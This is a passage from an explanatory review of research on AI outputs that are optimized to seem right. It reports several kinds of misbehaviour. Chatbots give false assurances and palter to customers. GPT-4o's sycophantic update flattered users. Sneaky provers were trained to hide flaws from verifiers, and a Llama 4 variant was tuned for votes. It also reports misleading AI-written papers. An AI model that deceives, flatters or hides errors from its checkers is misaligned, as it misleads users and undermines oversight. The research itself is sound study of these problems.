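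The figures warrant some caution because AI models did most of the judging. An AI played the customer in training, and the satisfaction ratings also appear to have come from one. To check o3-mini's labels, Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to judge 30 conversations, with ten people for each kind of language. They hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

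The AI judge matched the majority in 70 to 90 percent of cases, and in every case where at least 80 percent of people agreed. But a majority means little when the individual votes are close to random. In another study, 300 people saw the AI judge's verdict with its reasons, and on average 89 to 96 percent agreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that the reasons probably influenced the participants. The studies of one-sided explanations suggest that people would also have accepted many wrong verdicts.

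The rates of false assurance are the strongest evidence in the paper because they don't depend on such subjective labels, since the researchers set the product features themselves. The much smaller increases outside the shopping task suggest that the habit only partly carried over to situations the assistant had not trained on.

### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

All of these methods assume that a rater's choice expresses a preference. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested a similar assumption with photographs. They asked people which of two faces they preferred, then secretly handed them the photo of the other one. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time and often explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

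*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when an answer they rejected is presented as their choice, using the kind of comparison that developers use for RLHF. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, they saw one answer under a heading that said they had selected it, and had to explain why it was better. Four times per worker, it was the answer they had rejected. The workers reported only 18 of these 200 swaps, and 39 workers reported none.

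In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The worker chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and one of the brightest objects in the sky. The worker praised this rejected answer as specific and accurate.

However, the 91 percent of swaps that went unreported overstates how blind people were to them. In 69 of the 200 explanations, people gave reasons that fit their original choice, and in 42 the reasons fit the swapped answer. Most of the others were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it." Of the explanations that fit a particular answer, 62 percent therefore fit the original choice. The people who gave those reasons apparently remembered what they had liked and either didn't read the page closely or didn't bother to object. Language models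 classified the explanations, with some manual checking.

The experiment gives better grounds for doubting the reasons raters write down than the choices they make, since some people gave sensible-sounding reasons for the answer they had just rejected. A developer who reads such comments to find out whether raters reward accuracy or style may learn little from them. The experiment does not show that the preferences in RLHF data are wrong, because developers record the choice itself and nobody swaps it afterwards.

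Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in one dataset of conversations received ratings across the entire scale. It suggests that raters may have no real preference about routine content such as greetings, and recommends asking people to rate the same item twice to see which ratings are stable.

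Wu also tested how much unreliable choices matter by training reward models on about 160,000 comparisons and reversing some of the labels at random. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16 percent of the labels were reversed in a very small model, and when 33 percent were reversed in a larger one. The usual check on a reward model is how often it ranks pairs correctly, and the very small model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points with 30 percent of the labels reversed.

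Reversing half the labels removes all information about what people prefer. Using a reward model trained on these labels to choose the best of up to 64 answers didn't improve the answers, as judged by a model trained on the original labels, but the reward model's scores for the winning answers still rose with the number of candidates. The small model's scores also became more strongly correlated with length (rank correlation 0.39). Random mistakes by raters cancel out across many comparisons, so they don't favor polished answers by themselves. But they weaken the signal, and a reward model may then rely more on surface features such as length.

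Developers could replace human raters with language models, as the shopping experiments did. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen an answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, and the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of cases. But when Wu described a model's choice correctly, said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91 percent of the time.

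## Training experiments that reward being easy to check

A convincing mistake earns as much approval as a correct answer. One remedy is to count solutions as legible only if checkers accept the correct ones and reject wrong ones that look similar. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models towards this goal on school mathematics. A small model checked solutions during training, and people tested the results afterwards.

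### Completeness and soundness

The model that writes solutions is the *prover*, and the model that checks them is the *verifier*. The prover's solution to problem x is π(x). The function c(x, z) is 1 if solution z ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, and v(x, z) is the verifier's verdict, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). The prover's solutions are *checkable* if two conditions hold.

Completeness: c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every problem x.

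Soundness: for every x and every prover π′ from the same family of models, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness means that the prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means that no comparable model, even one trained to do so, can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. Because c depends only on the final answer, a flawed argument that happens to end in the right number counts as correct.

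Kirchner and colleagues prove that a certain game between prover and verifier has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold. The proof allows the provers to be any function and assumes a perfect verifier is available, so it doesn't show how well a weak verifier can do. Human checkers are also imperfect, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. In practice, Kirchner and colleagues settled for approximate versions of both conditions.

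### Rewards for helpful and sneaky solutions

Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then writes solutions to a separate set of problems. In the *helpful* role, it should produce right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the *sneaky* role, it is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and it should get the wrong solution past the verifier. The next round adds these solutions to the verifier's training examples, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Both models restart from their original weights each round, and only the verifier's examples change between rounds.

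The reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1 either way.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives a sample problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. Suppose the average score is 0, and the verifier scores a correct solution at 0.8 and a wrong solution, with the answer 75, at 0.5. The table shows what each solution would earn under this reward and under two alternatives the researchers tried.

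| Solution | Role | Main reward | Correctness-gated reward | Convincingness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (45) | Helpful | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong (75) | Helpful | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Right (45) | Sneaky | −0.8 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong (75) | Sneaky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the main reward, a helpful prover scores lower for a correct but unconvincing solution (−1) than for a convincing wrong one (−0.5). The correctness-gated reward avoids this by giving −2 to every solution that doesn't fit the prover's role, but it worked less well in training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could score well by recognizing the style without finding the error.

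They have some evidence for this. Under the main reward, a very small model could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did hardly better than chance in the last. Under the correctness-gated reward, the two stayed easy to tell apart throughout. A checker trained on examples can evidently pick up surface features too, and sneaky solutions help train it only as long as they look like the helpful ones.

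### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible.

Seventy-five paid contractors judged solutions from this prover, from the original model and from the helpful prover in each round of the game. They had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

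People checked solutions less accurately and more slowly when the prover was trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized solutions. The research paper shows their accuracy only as points on charts, and the main chart's scale runs from roughly 65 to 85 percent. For errors to nearly double within that range, accuracy must have fallen from a little over 80 percent to about 70 percent or less. The drop was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where users most need to catch mistakes.

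Some of this drop may come from length alone, since a reader with 45 seconds may not reach the end of a long solution. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test people without a time limit, so the result may not hold for more careful checks.

The game balanced correctness and legibility better. The helpful prover kept about half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. People's accuracy in checking its solutions rose over the rounds, but only to about where it had been for the original model, so the game didn't make solutions easier to check than they had been at the start.

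The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. There is weaker evidence that people can also catch errors a model has learned to hide. The sneaky prover's flaws became subtler over training. In an early round, it wrote that 5 × 9 = 36 and gave the father's age as 36. Two rounds later, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, got 15 for Shawna's age, and correctly calculated from that that the father was 75. GPT-4 graded small portions of such solutions. Over the rounds, the worst portion of each solution stayed clearly flawed but the average portion improved, so the errors were concentrated in fewer places.

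People also caught fewer of these errors in later rounds. This decline appears without qualification in the abstract, but according to an appendix, it comes from a potentially flawed pilot. Only ten people took part, with a minute per solution, and they judged the rounds in order over about a month. Because of that order, the pilot can't show how much of the decline came from the solutions themselves. Fatigue or boredom would have lowered accuracy in later rounds even if the solutions had been equally hard, and practice would have made the measured decline smaller than the true one.

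### Rewarding only convincingness

The last column of the table shows the most direct test of optimizing answers to seem right. The prover is given no role, and its reward is the verifier's score, much as in ordinary RLHF. Kirchner and colleagues ran each round until fewer than 20 percent of the prover's answers were correct. They then added right and wrong solutions from the whole round to the verifier's training examples and began another round.

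A prover that keeps optimizing a fixed verifier's score can therefore end up mostly wrong, which matches the late fall in true scores that Gao and colleagues measured. But retraining the verifier generally postponed the collapse. After enough retraining with medium-sized verifiers, accuracy held up until training ended at 8,000 steps. These verifiers could improve because the researchers knew the right answers and could label every convincing mistake as wrong. Human raters who label the examples themselves would teach the verifier any mistake that fools them.

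The effect of this training on human readers is unclear. When people judged solutions from the ends of three successive rounds, their accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds. These judgments also come from the flawed pilot, where practice could have hidden a rise in difficulty and fatigue could have hidden an improvement. All three rounds used the same kind of reward, and there was no measure of how often people would have accepted wrong solutions from the model before training. Wen and colleagues' experiment on approval was informative because it included that baseline.

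### Known answers and a verifier of the right size

The game worked with verifiers trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range, training became unstable. One prover answered the question about Shawna's father with repeated statements that it would define useful notation, and a total of $385. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool in later rounds.

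Kirchner and colleagues think that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They also acknowledge that other training settings might have made training work in both cases. Either way, a developer can't assume that the best available verifier is the best one to train against.

The larger verifiers within the working range were harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers solely to attack the verifiers. After the opening round, none found a reliable trick against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier ten times smaller stayed vulnerable until the fourth round after the opening one. However, the researchers tested only three kinds of attack, and soundness requires that every attack fail.

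The need for known answers is a more serious restriction. School mathematics has them, but people rely on legibility most when the answers aren't known. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on many subjects with known answers would stay legible in subjects without them. They couldn't test this with a single dataset of fairly easy problems.

### Repeating the game with other models

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) repeated the training on much smaller open models, with Llama 2 as the prover and a version of Qwen2 as the verifier. Their prover got 22.3 percent of test problems right, compared with 57.0 percent for a prover trained only for correctness. They then left the accurate model unchanged and trained a second model to rewrite its solutions in checkable form, which kept accuracy at 56.9 percent.

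Kim and Lee ran no human tests, and one of their examples suggests why such tests are needed. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the rewritten solution calculates 3 × 42 = 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version has the same two steps but gives the incorrect answer 126. Kim and Lee describe the trained solutions as shorter and more structured. A reader can easily add 42 and 126, but in a harder problem the missing step might be the one a person most needs to see.

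In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether training for correct answers still makes reasoning harder to follow. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 40 kinds of task, then removed the final answer from each piece of reasoning and had GPT-4o mini infer it, once with the original question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

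For the 3-billion-parameter model, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. Training for correctness therefore doesn't consistently raise or lower legibility in this sense. On tasks such as manipulating a matrix, the model learned shortcuts, and its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Adding a reward for sufficiency fixed this without lowering accuracy.

However, reasoning can be sufficient without being easy to check. A clear argument for a wrong answer can get a perfect score if GPT-4o mini gives that answer both with and without the question. If GPT-4o mini corrects the mistake when given the question, its two answers differ and the score drops to zero, so the measure can penalize reasoning because its error is easy to catch.

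### Whether a weaker model can finish the reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues cut off a stronger model's reasoning at various points and had a weaker model try to finish it. This test at least requires the weaker model to get the right answer. They applied it to about 84,000 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission puzzles, and averaged the weaker models' accuracy over all the cut-off points.

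The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh by this measure. More accurate models tended to score somewhat lower (correlation −0.39), but Kimi K2 Thinking, among the four most accurate, came first, and DeepSeek-R1, which was about as accurate, came third. The paper therefore overstates the pattern when it describes the highest-performing models as ranking lowest.

This ranking uses only reasoning that led to right answers, so it doesn't test whether the weaker model can catch wrong ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which a weak model had to flag wrong reasoning. In some examples, a larger model had planted a wrong answer partway through the reasoning and carried it to the conclusion. The table shows how closely the results on these planted errors correlated with the first measure for one weak checker, Phi-3-Mini. A correlation of 1 would mean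 both tests rank the strong models identically.

| Task | Correlation with the share of flags that were justified | Correlation with the share of wrong reasoning caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Law-school puzzles | 0.82 | −0.32 |

The second column matters more here because it reflects false acceptances. On mathematics, weaker models more often caught the errors in reasoning they could continue. On the law-school puzzles, they raised fewer false alarms about such reasoning, but it is unclear whether they caught more errors, because a correlation of −0.32 across so few models could easily be due to chance. On the science questions, no relation remained once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that the weak models lacked the facts needed to check the science, however clear the reasoning was.

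Roytburg and colleagues also scored the reasoning with public reward models. On problems that all 12 models had solved, these scores were almost unrelated to whether weaker models could continue the reasoning (correlations between about −0.09 and 0). Training on such scores would therefore do little to encourage reasoning that a weaker model can use.

Developers can directly reward reasoning that another model can continue. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning at a random point and rewarded the model if a smaller one went on to reach the right answer. Accuracy on a set of competition problems was 77.0 percent, compared with 76.2 percent from rewarding correct answers alone, so this kind of training needn't make a model less accurate.

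*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model when other models, given its unfinished reasoning, reached the same answer it did, right or wrong. By itself, this reward lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points in one model and 2.2 in another. Separate training on correct answers made up for the loss. The resulting reasoning also got higher readability ratings, but these came from another model.

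### Whether a model can stand in for a person

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also helped human checkers. Their main human test is still the best evidence that a model can stand in for a human checker, and no later group appears to have repeated it on current models. The test covers one kind of problem, which most adults can solve given time. The small verifier and the contractors presumably had trouble with similar things, such as long or muddled calculations.

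Models and people can also differ greatly as readers, as they did in Hong and Roth's study of explanations. A model can read thousands of repetitive words without getting bored, and a person may know from experience that a result is absurd.

Pal, Bau and Singh compared models and people more directly in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026). They removed the stated answer from one model's reasoning about medical calculations and gave the remaining reasoning to other models. This raised agreement between pairs of models from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent, but some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare then rated reasoning produced in four ways on how clear it was, how easy it was to follow, and how confident they were that they had understood it.

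People gave higher ratings to the kinds of reasoning that led models to agree with each other. The ratings tracked this agreement more closely than the models' accuracy, but the pattern is very tentative because the study compared only four kinds of reasoning. Pal and colleagues didn't ask people to solve problems using the reasoning, because many participants lacked the medical knowledge. The study therefore links a model's ability to follow an argument to whether people *feel* they understand it, and an argument that leads several models to the same wrong answer may feel just as clear to a person.

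## Observations of deployed chatbots

Companies also tune their products to what users like, on a much larger scale than these experiments. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later, OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

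### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the shift larger.

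Before launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared users given the new version with users of the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

The weakness in OpenAI's A/B tests was in what they measured, since A/B tests have a control group. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn approval by agreeing with users should do well on all of these, even if the users end up worse informed.

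*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give testers' impressions more weight, and block a launch over problems such as deception even when user trials look good. Its account contains no figures, and the company had changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal.

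*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot towards replies that users would mark with a "Love" reaction. The researchers randomly assigned users to versions that gave this signal no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight, and each version answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose by 9.7 percent with moderate weight and 28 percent with heavy weight. Because users were assigned at random, the increase can be attributed to the training, which the researchers thought had mainly changed the model's personality. The version with heavy weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye.

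### How a vote becomes a score

Developers also compete on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, the website that supplied preferences for Wen and colleagues' general reward model, visitors vote without knowing which models they are comparing. To turn these votes into scores, the site gives each model a strength β and relates strengths to choices as reward models usually do:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

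This is the Bradley–Terry model. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and leaderboards usually rescale them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of the votes.

The scores measure preference, whatever its cause. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high, and introduced an adjustment called *style control*. It adds a term for differences in style to the log-odds that A wins:

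log-odds = β_A − β_B + γ · z.

Here z contains four differences between the two answers, in length and number of headers, lists and bold passages, and γ contains the weight of each difference. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500. It then standardizes the results and estimates the weights from the same votes as the strengths. Length had a weight of 0.249, and the other three had weights of 0.031 or less.

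Suppose model A wins 54 percent of its votes against model B, and its answers are always longer by one standard deviation on this measure. A's log-odds of winning are 0.16, a lead of 28 points. Length accounts for 0.249, or 43 points. With length adjusted for, A trails by 15 points, and the statistical model predicts that it would win only 48 percent of votes if their answers were equally long.

The table shows how the adjustment changed some real ranks in August 2024. Models can share a rank.

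| Model | Unadjusted rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini fell from a shared sixth place to eleventh. LMSYS calls length the dominant factor, and length does have the largest weight, but formatting affected the ranks of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Opus more than length did.

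### A model customized for votes

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena's leaderboard, where it came second. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's later statement that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version wrote longer, more engaging answers than the public version and used many more emojis.

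The experimental version of Llama 4 dropped to fifth place with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Neowin reports that the unmodified model later ranked below months-old rivals. The two versions may have differed in substance as well as style. Even so, a developer could evidently gain many places by tuning a model for votes, and style control removed only some of that advantage.

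### Style control in 2026

The leaderboard of the site now called Arena has used style control by default since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RSI Arena*). In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena experimented with also correcting for the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search leaderboard went back to unadjusted scores in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

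In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison that it inserts into ordinary chats. It found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, and it now corrects for both. In June, it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that uses signals such as file downloads and retries. People may download a file because they find it useful, but a download doesn't show that they understand it.

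On July 27, 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first on Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government, and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found no evidence that rankings adjusted for style track ability better than unadjusted ones, although this adjusted ranking will seem more believable to anyone who expects GPT-5.3 to be the better model.

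An analysis of 137,293 French-language votes compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model capability. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with the index was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. These differences could be due to chance. The comparison also didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether their large changes in rank were justified.

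Style control may remove real quality along with superficial appeal. In the model of drafts, it subtracts the part of the rating J that length and formatting predict. If headings help readers find the step they need, or longer answers are more complete, that part includes some understanding U. Zilinskas and colleagues estimate that answers with one standard deviation more bold text have 11 percent higher odds of winning, after controlling for the other features and the model that wrote the answer. They can't tell whether voters like bold text itself or whether better answers tend to contain more of it.

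Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the analysis that adjusted only for formatting, it was associated with 30 percent higher odds after a single question but 7 percent higher odds after several. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But users choose whether to continue, so longer conversations may involve different people and questions. A website could settle this by randomly varying the formatting of otherwise identical answers, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend.

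### Retraining models on visitors' votes

Huang and colleagues used AI agents as developers to observe what happens when developers have access to votes. Ten agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors to a conference and a website then voted on the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72 percent of decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Each agent received the records of its own chatbot's 213 to 276 comparisons and had three more days to improve the chatbot.

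In a second round of voting, eight of the ten chatbots had gained on a fixed reference model, even after style control. Their benchmark results hardly changed, and the chatbots that gained more with voters did not gain more on benchmarks (correlation −0.19). But with only ten chatbots, a moderate correlation in either direction could have gone undetected.

One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged its chatbot to write more. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, 172 points, as its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Many of its earlier answers had been very short, so the extra text may well have been information people wanted rather than padding. Another chatbot cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference model.

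Some of the gains may have come from the extra time and computing power rather than from what the agents learned from people's choices. The experiment can't separate the two because no agent worked for three more days without the votes.

### AI prose that is hard to read

Some users complain that chatbots are becoming harder to read, the opposite of what we would expect if chatbots were simply getting better at seeming clear. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of Claude Code and other coding agents. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at Waterloo, built a Claudish translator that received over a million views on X.

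Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for features that earlier research has linked to difficulty in reading. They counted several kinds:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| A clause that leaves out "that" before its subject | "the job you hate" |
| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| A lifeless subject with a verb for living things | a conversation "eating its own tail" |
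| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Related words far apart | a verb many words after its subject |
| Rare word combinations | two words that never occur together in a large sample of text |

The researchers collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from 14 models. Nine of the models were at or near the frontier, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6, and five were small open models. Another AI model played the user in the conversations and coding sessions.

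All nine leading models used more inanimate subjects and rarer word combinations than people did. In conversation, most also put related words further apart, strung more nouns together and left out "that" more often. But the human texts did not closely match the models' output. For casual chats, they were film and television subtitles, which are mostly spoken dialogue. For inanimate subjects and rare word combinations, they were essays by school students.

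In a second comparison, Clark and colleagues kept the content roughly the same by machine-translating every sentence into Japanese and back. If "calendar it" came back as "put it on the calendar", the model could have expressed the same meaning more conventionally. For nearly all the leading models, the original text had rarer word combinations than the translated version. It also generally used nouns as verbs more often, had more inanimate subjects, and left out "that" more often. The differences were smaller in essays.

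Machine translation tends to replace unusual phrasing with common phrasing, so some of this difference would probably appear with any writer. But the text of the small Llama models changed little, which suggests that translation doesn't explain all of it. Among three versions of the small model Olmo, the effect grew from the base model to the one trained to follow instructions, and again to the one trained to reason. The dense prose therefore seems to come from later training.

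Progress doesn't inevitably lead to this, however. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features. In eight of them, the two models' 95 percent intervals didn't overlap.

Clark and colleagues counted linguistic features but did not test readers. A programmer may have no trouble with a string of technical nouns that would stop someone else. The complaints about Claudish do not show how often people misunderstand it either, since someone may find a report tiresome and still understand all of it.

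### Training a model to be brief

Clark and colleagues suspect that the density comes from rewarding models for correct answers while limiting how much they can write. To test whether such pressure can change grammar, they trained a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences. The reward was

R = c · f − λL,

where c is 1 if the sentence described the event correctly and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if it had the right format and 0 otherwise, L is its length in tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. Many events had both a longer and a shorter correct wording, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote".

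Some runs also included the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, with a weight β. In theory, the best policy then raises the log-odds of a wording that is Δ tokens shorter by

λΔ / β.

If β is 0.04 and the wording saves one token, a penalty of 0.01 raises the chance of choosing the shorter version from 50 percent to 56 percent. A penalty of 0.1 raises it to 92 percent. Without the penalty for drifting, only the length of training limits the shift.

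When penalized for length but not for drifting, the model left out an optional "that" more than 98 percent of the time. People are more likely to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict. Without either penalty, the model's preference varied between runs, from never choosing the shorter version to always choosing it.

A penalty on length predictably produces shorter sentences. It is more informative that the habit of omitting "that" spread to phrases the model had not trained on, such as "sure (that) the door was locked". Of four less closely related constructions, only one was affected, with the model coming to prefer "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house", and this happened only without the penalty for drifting. The experiment didn't test whether the model began to stack nouns or turn them into verbs. It shows that a reward for brevity can make grammar less human,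 but not that this reward produced Claudish.

### Why chatbots can be both polished and dense

Developers may train the same model on both votes and automatic checks, which encourage different habits. People tend to vote for longer answers with visible structure. A program that checks whether code works doesn't reward explanations, so they are an obvious thing to cut if there is pressure to use fewer tokens. Clark and colleagues consider automatic checks the more plausible source of the compression, because human feedback usually makes answers longer. But rewarding correctness doesn't necessarily make text shorter. The solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' study grew longer under that reward and still became unintelligible.

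An answer can also be polished but dense, with neat headings above sentences full of long strings of nouns. Votes may do little to prevent this. In the French data, standard readability scores had almost no relation to winning once Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for the other features. But these scores mostly reflect word and sentence length, so they could miss the difficulties that Clark and colleagues counted.

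Readers may be more likely to notice that they haven't understood a text when its prose is dense than when it is polished. But as with hard-to-read typefaces, noticing the difficulty may not be enough to help them find errors. For example, someone who can't follow a coding agent's report may still approve its changes because the program runs.

Rewards based on user ratings or code tests don't measure whether people understand the output. A user can press thumbs-up before trying to apply an explanation, and code can pass its tests without anyone understanding it. Observing finished chatbots also can't establish which reward caused which habit, because Claude, GPT and Llama differ in data, size and training all at once. Developers could find out by training copies of one model with different rewards, planting errors in the explanations each copy writes, and counting how many of those errors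 readers catch.

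## AI-written papers that passed peer review

Since 2025, peer reviewers have accepted several papers that AI systems largely or entirely wrote, even though reviewers should be harder to impress than people who rate chatbots. Most accounts of these cases come from the systems' developers, who chose which papers to submit and which successes to announce.

### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

The AI Scientist-v2 is a system that generates a research idea, writes and runs code to test it, and writes a paper about the results. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe submitting three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invites negative results. Its organizers agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some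 of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones.

One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's threshold and put it in roughly the top 45 percent of submissions. The other two papers scored too low. The team withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand, because researchers had not yet agreed on how to treat AI-written papers.

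The paper was about whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as a new arithmetic expression made of known numbers and operators. It proposed penalizing a network during training when its internal representation changes a lot from one symbol to the next. On artificial arithmetic problems, the penalty did not significantly help and sometimes made learning worse. The reviewers praised how clearly the paper presented this negative result. They also wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should work, and tests on other tasks and kinds of network.

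Yamada and colleagues found more serious faults when they reviewed the paper themselves. A caption gave a wrong interpretation of a chart, another chart contradicted the text, and the paper did not cite the 1997 article that introduced the type of network it used. They also found from the code that the training and test problems overlapped by about 57 percent.

That overlap weakens the paper's main finding. Suppose 57 percent of the test problems also appeared in training, and a network solves all of those and half of the new ones. Its test score would be 78.5 percent. A method that raised its accuracy on new problems from 50 to 70 percent would raise the test score only to 87.1 percent, so a useful method could look like a weak one. A reviewer could hardly have discovered the overlap from a four-page paper.

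The description of the method was also misleading. The system had applied the penalty to the input embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network. Readers could easily think that it applied the penalty to the hidden states, the network's running summary of what it has read so far. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described the method in this mistaken way, and was "confident but not absolutely certain" that the evaluation was correct. Another reviewer recommended acceptance with a 6, while choosing a confidence level that means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

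People also did some of the selecting. The team picked three of the roughly 40 ideas the system generated, ran the whole process several times for each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team also checked that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, so they did not select on polish alone. Nobody edited the text, code or results of the submitted papers.

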